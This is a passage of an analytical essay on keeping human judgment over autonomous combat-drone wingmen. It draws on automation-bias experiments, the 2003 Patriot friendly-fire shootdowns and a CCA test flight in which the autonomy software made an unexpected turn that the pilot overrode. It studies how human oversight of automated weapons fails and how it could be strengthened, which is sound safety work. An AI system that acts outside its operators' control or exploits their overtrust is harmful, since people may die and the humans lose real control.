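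| What can change before launch | Very little, because launch follows within seconds | The target may turn away, the track may break, or someone may report that the aircraft is friendly | All of that, and aircraft the pilot never considered may enter the area |
| When the pilot has to think | At the busiest time | Earlier in the engagement | Before the fight, perhaps before takeoff |

When pilots approve each shot, they decide with the latest information but have the least time to consider it. This approach works best with one or two wingmen, or when the first shots come early. With four wingmen, the pilot may approve requests in the order they appear, even if the fourth target is the most dangerous.

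Approving a shot in advance lets the pilot make the decision at a better moment. If the pilot approves a target at 80 kilometers, the wingman might fire 58 seconds later, at 45 kilometers. The pilot's judgment still largely holds if nothing important has changed in that time, but software can check for only some changes. If a radio call reports that a damaged friendly jet is returning, for example, the pilot has to hear it and cancel the shot in time.

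When authorizing attacks on a class of targets, the pilot or a commander can take an hour to decide, which is the best answer to the shortage of time. However, nobody judges the individual aircraft, so this form of authorization is safest in airspace that no friendly or civilian aircraft has reason to enter, provided that all their crews know about it.

### How people treat a computer's advice

Giving a person the final say protects friendly aircraft only if that person sometimes disagrees with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

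*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted AI advice far too much in simulated decisions to kill. In one experiment, 135 people played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

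When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time and grew more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. They had no time limit for each decision, so time pressure can't explain the result.

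The participants were not military personnel, and they relied on an uncertain memory of a picture they had barely seen. People with better training and evidence performed better in a newer experiment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to sort aircraft into friend and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

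Of all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common.

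The figures come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft shapes. A pilot looking at a symbol for a target 80 kilometers away has no such guide. The pilot's training is more like the cadets', but the pilot's ability to check the answer is closer to that of Holbrook's participants. No published experiment appears to have put fighter pilots in this position, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 58 percent, or outside that range.

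People can also distrust a computer that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected the result. Their own experiment is less informative about this error because they counted every unchanged answer as a rejection. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice.

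A good record can make the problem worse. A 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these mistakes with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A pilot may therefore be least likely to notice a wrong identification when it comes from a wingman that has correctly identified every target for six months.

Armies already use AI advice on targets, mostly on the ground. In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, to give commanders in minutes advice that used to take hours or days. We can't tell from this how often the commanders caught its mistakes. Israel's Lavender system, which searches for suspected combatants, became notorious after reports that operators had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think those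 reports were probably wrong and that the important choice was the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If so, the decision worth examining came long before any individual strike, as it would when a pilot approves a class of targets.

### A minute to decide

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that can detect, classify and engage targets with little human help. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a series of ordinary faults led to the shot.

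The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. As the jet began its descent, its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

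The crew had about a minute, roughly nine times as long as the pilot in the example has for each request, and did not have to fly an aircraft. But they were watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They followed the rules of engagement and fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

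Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile left. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains how this failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. A director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to ready caused an interceptor to fire. With no ballistic missile at the expected location, the interceptor's own seeker picked up a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

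The second case is more disturbing for CCA designers because the launch required a human to act, and the man who gave the order didn't know, or had forgotten, what it would do. A pilot who approves "prepare to engage" for one wingman could make the same mistake if another wingman, in a different mode, would fire on the same command.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms against nine real attacks. The board faulted Patriot's largely automatic design, which was meant for heavy missile attacks, and called for more control by the operators.

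The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. A CCA pilot may have the advantage of being able to let a wingman take the risk of waiting, but not if the wingman is the pilot's only protection from the enemy.

### Is this any different from leading human wingmen?

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that flight leaders have never inspected every shot. A leader tells a human wingman to take the northern group, and the wingman picks a target and fires. People still consider the leader in control of the formation. Pilots also fire their own missiles at symbols on a display, often using tracks from another aircraft's radar. If that counts as a meaningful decision today, it arguably still counts when an uncrewed wingman carries the missile.

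There are also arguments for the machine. Software doesn't feel fear or the squadron rivalry that may have hurried the F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994. Engineers can run it through thousands of simulated encounters before a flight, which no human wingman could do. An uncrewed aircraft can also risk a closer look. Without wingmen, a pilot would face the same opponents with fewer missiles and perhaps less information, and might have to decide even faster.

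Critics reply that a human wingman gives the leader a second judgment as well as a second aircraft. The wingman looks at the evidence, knows the mission's purpose, and can say "that's one of ours" for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand. He or she can also refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. Human wingmen tend to make different mistakes from one another, while four copies of the same software may misread the same friendly formation in the same way and send the pilot four high-confidence requests to fire in the same minute.

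In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has worked on CCAs describes the first flight of the autonomy software aboard one of the aircraft. The task was to hold an altitude and speed inside an area on a map, which would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot had to order it onto a safe heading. The test pilot felt less like a pilot than a dog handler, and argues that crews must learn to judge which surprises are clever and which are faults.

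That is a reasonable demand for a patrol route, because the supervisor can watch an odd turn for a while and see where it leads. The supervisor has no time to do that with a surprising choice of target. The author expects software to run the whole flight one day, "except for target selection and weapon employment."

Defenders can answer that human wingmen are an imperfect safeguard, since the second F-15 pilot did not prevent the 1994 shootdown. Software can also reject an order, such as one to attack an aircraft that has sent a friendly reply. These points are fair, but software can reject orders only for reasons its designers thought of, and the 1994 case is a better argument for adding an independent check than for removing one.

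The comparison with a human wingman is fairly convincing when the pilot names the target. The pilot has then done what leaders do when they assign a target to a human, but should examine the target more carefully because nobody aboard the CCA will. The comparison is much less convincing when the pilot authorizes attacks on a class of targets. A human wingman with permission to attack any hostile aircraft in an area still identifies each one, whereas no person does so for a CCA.

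### What would help

**Limits set before flight** let people make part of the decision without time pressure. The Tornado inquiry called for a much tighter description of the missiles, based on what Iraq had. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. For a wingman, planners could rule out shots near those corridors or at aircraft below a certain height. But limits work only if everyone plans around the same ones. The Tornado was following the published procedure for its return, and whoever wrote the procedure had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries could fire. Tight limits will also exclude some real enemies, especially those using an aircraft or a route that nobody expected.

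**Showing the basis of an identification** gives the pilot something to disagree with. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system about its classifications. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs make people check the advice for themselves. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A pilot with 7 seconds could use one line of evidence but not a page of sensor data.

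Confidence labels are a riskier shortcut. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label carried no information about whether an answer was correct. The cadets still gave weight to the label, which would be sensible if it were honest but dangerous if it were misleading.

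**Training** seems to help, but the Army's experience is discouraging. Hawley writes that the Army added cases like those of 2003 to its courses but barely lengthened the courses, and that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. In 2013 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley thinks that crews need long practice with difficult cases, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic. CCA pilots would need such practice on top of everything else a fighter pilot has to learn.

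**Refusal as the default** means that the wingman doesn't fire unless the pilot says yes, so a request the pilot never saw couldn't lead to a launch. It also allows more time before a shot, which would probably have saved the Tornado. But at 600 meters per second, every ten seconds of waiting uses up 6 kilometers of range, and a pilot who answers only three of four requests leaves one opponent unattacked. The F/A-18 case suggests that the control that permits a launch should do nothing else. Keeping the launchers on standby was a form of refusal by default, and it failed because the order that took them off standby also had an ordinary meaning. The control should also work the same way on every wingman.

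Treating no answer as a refusal does little to stop a pilot from pressing "yes" by habit. Regular simulator practice that includes requests to fire on friendly tracks could teach pilots to expect some requests to be wrong. The test pilot in War on the Rocks would go further and include the operator's available attention in the risk calculation. A wingman that detected its pilot was in a hard turn might then be limited to requesting shots in the pilot's defense.

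**Moving the decision to another crew member** adds the most time. A back-seater who could give the wingmen 80 percent of the 67 seconds would have 13 seconds for each of four requests, and an operator in a radar aircraft with no other duties would have nearly 17. But waiting for someone else's approval can take too long, as the Army found. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley writes that the change in effect kept Patriot from fighting. Air combat at these ranges allows somewhat more time, but if passing each request to the radar aircraft and getting an answer takes ten seconds, its operator has no more time to examine the target than the pilot had.
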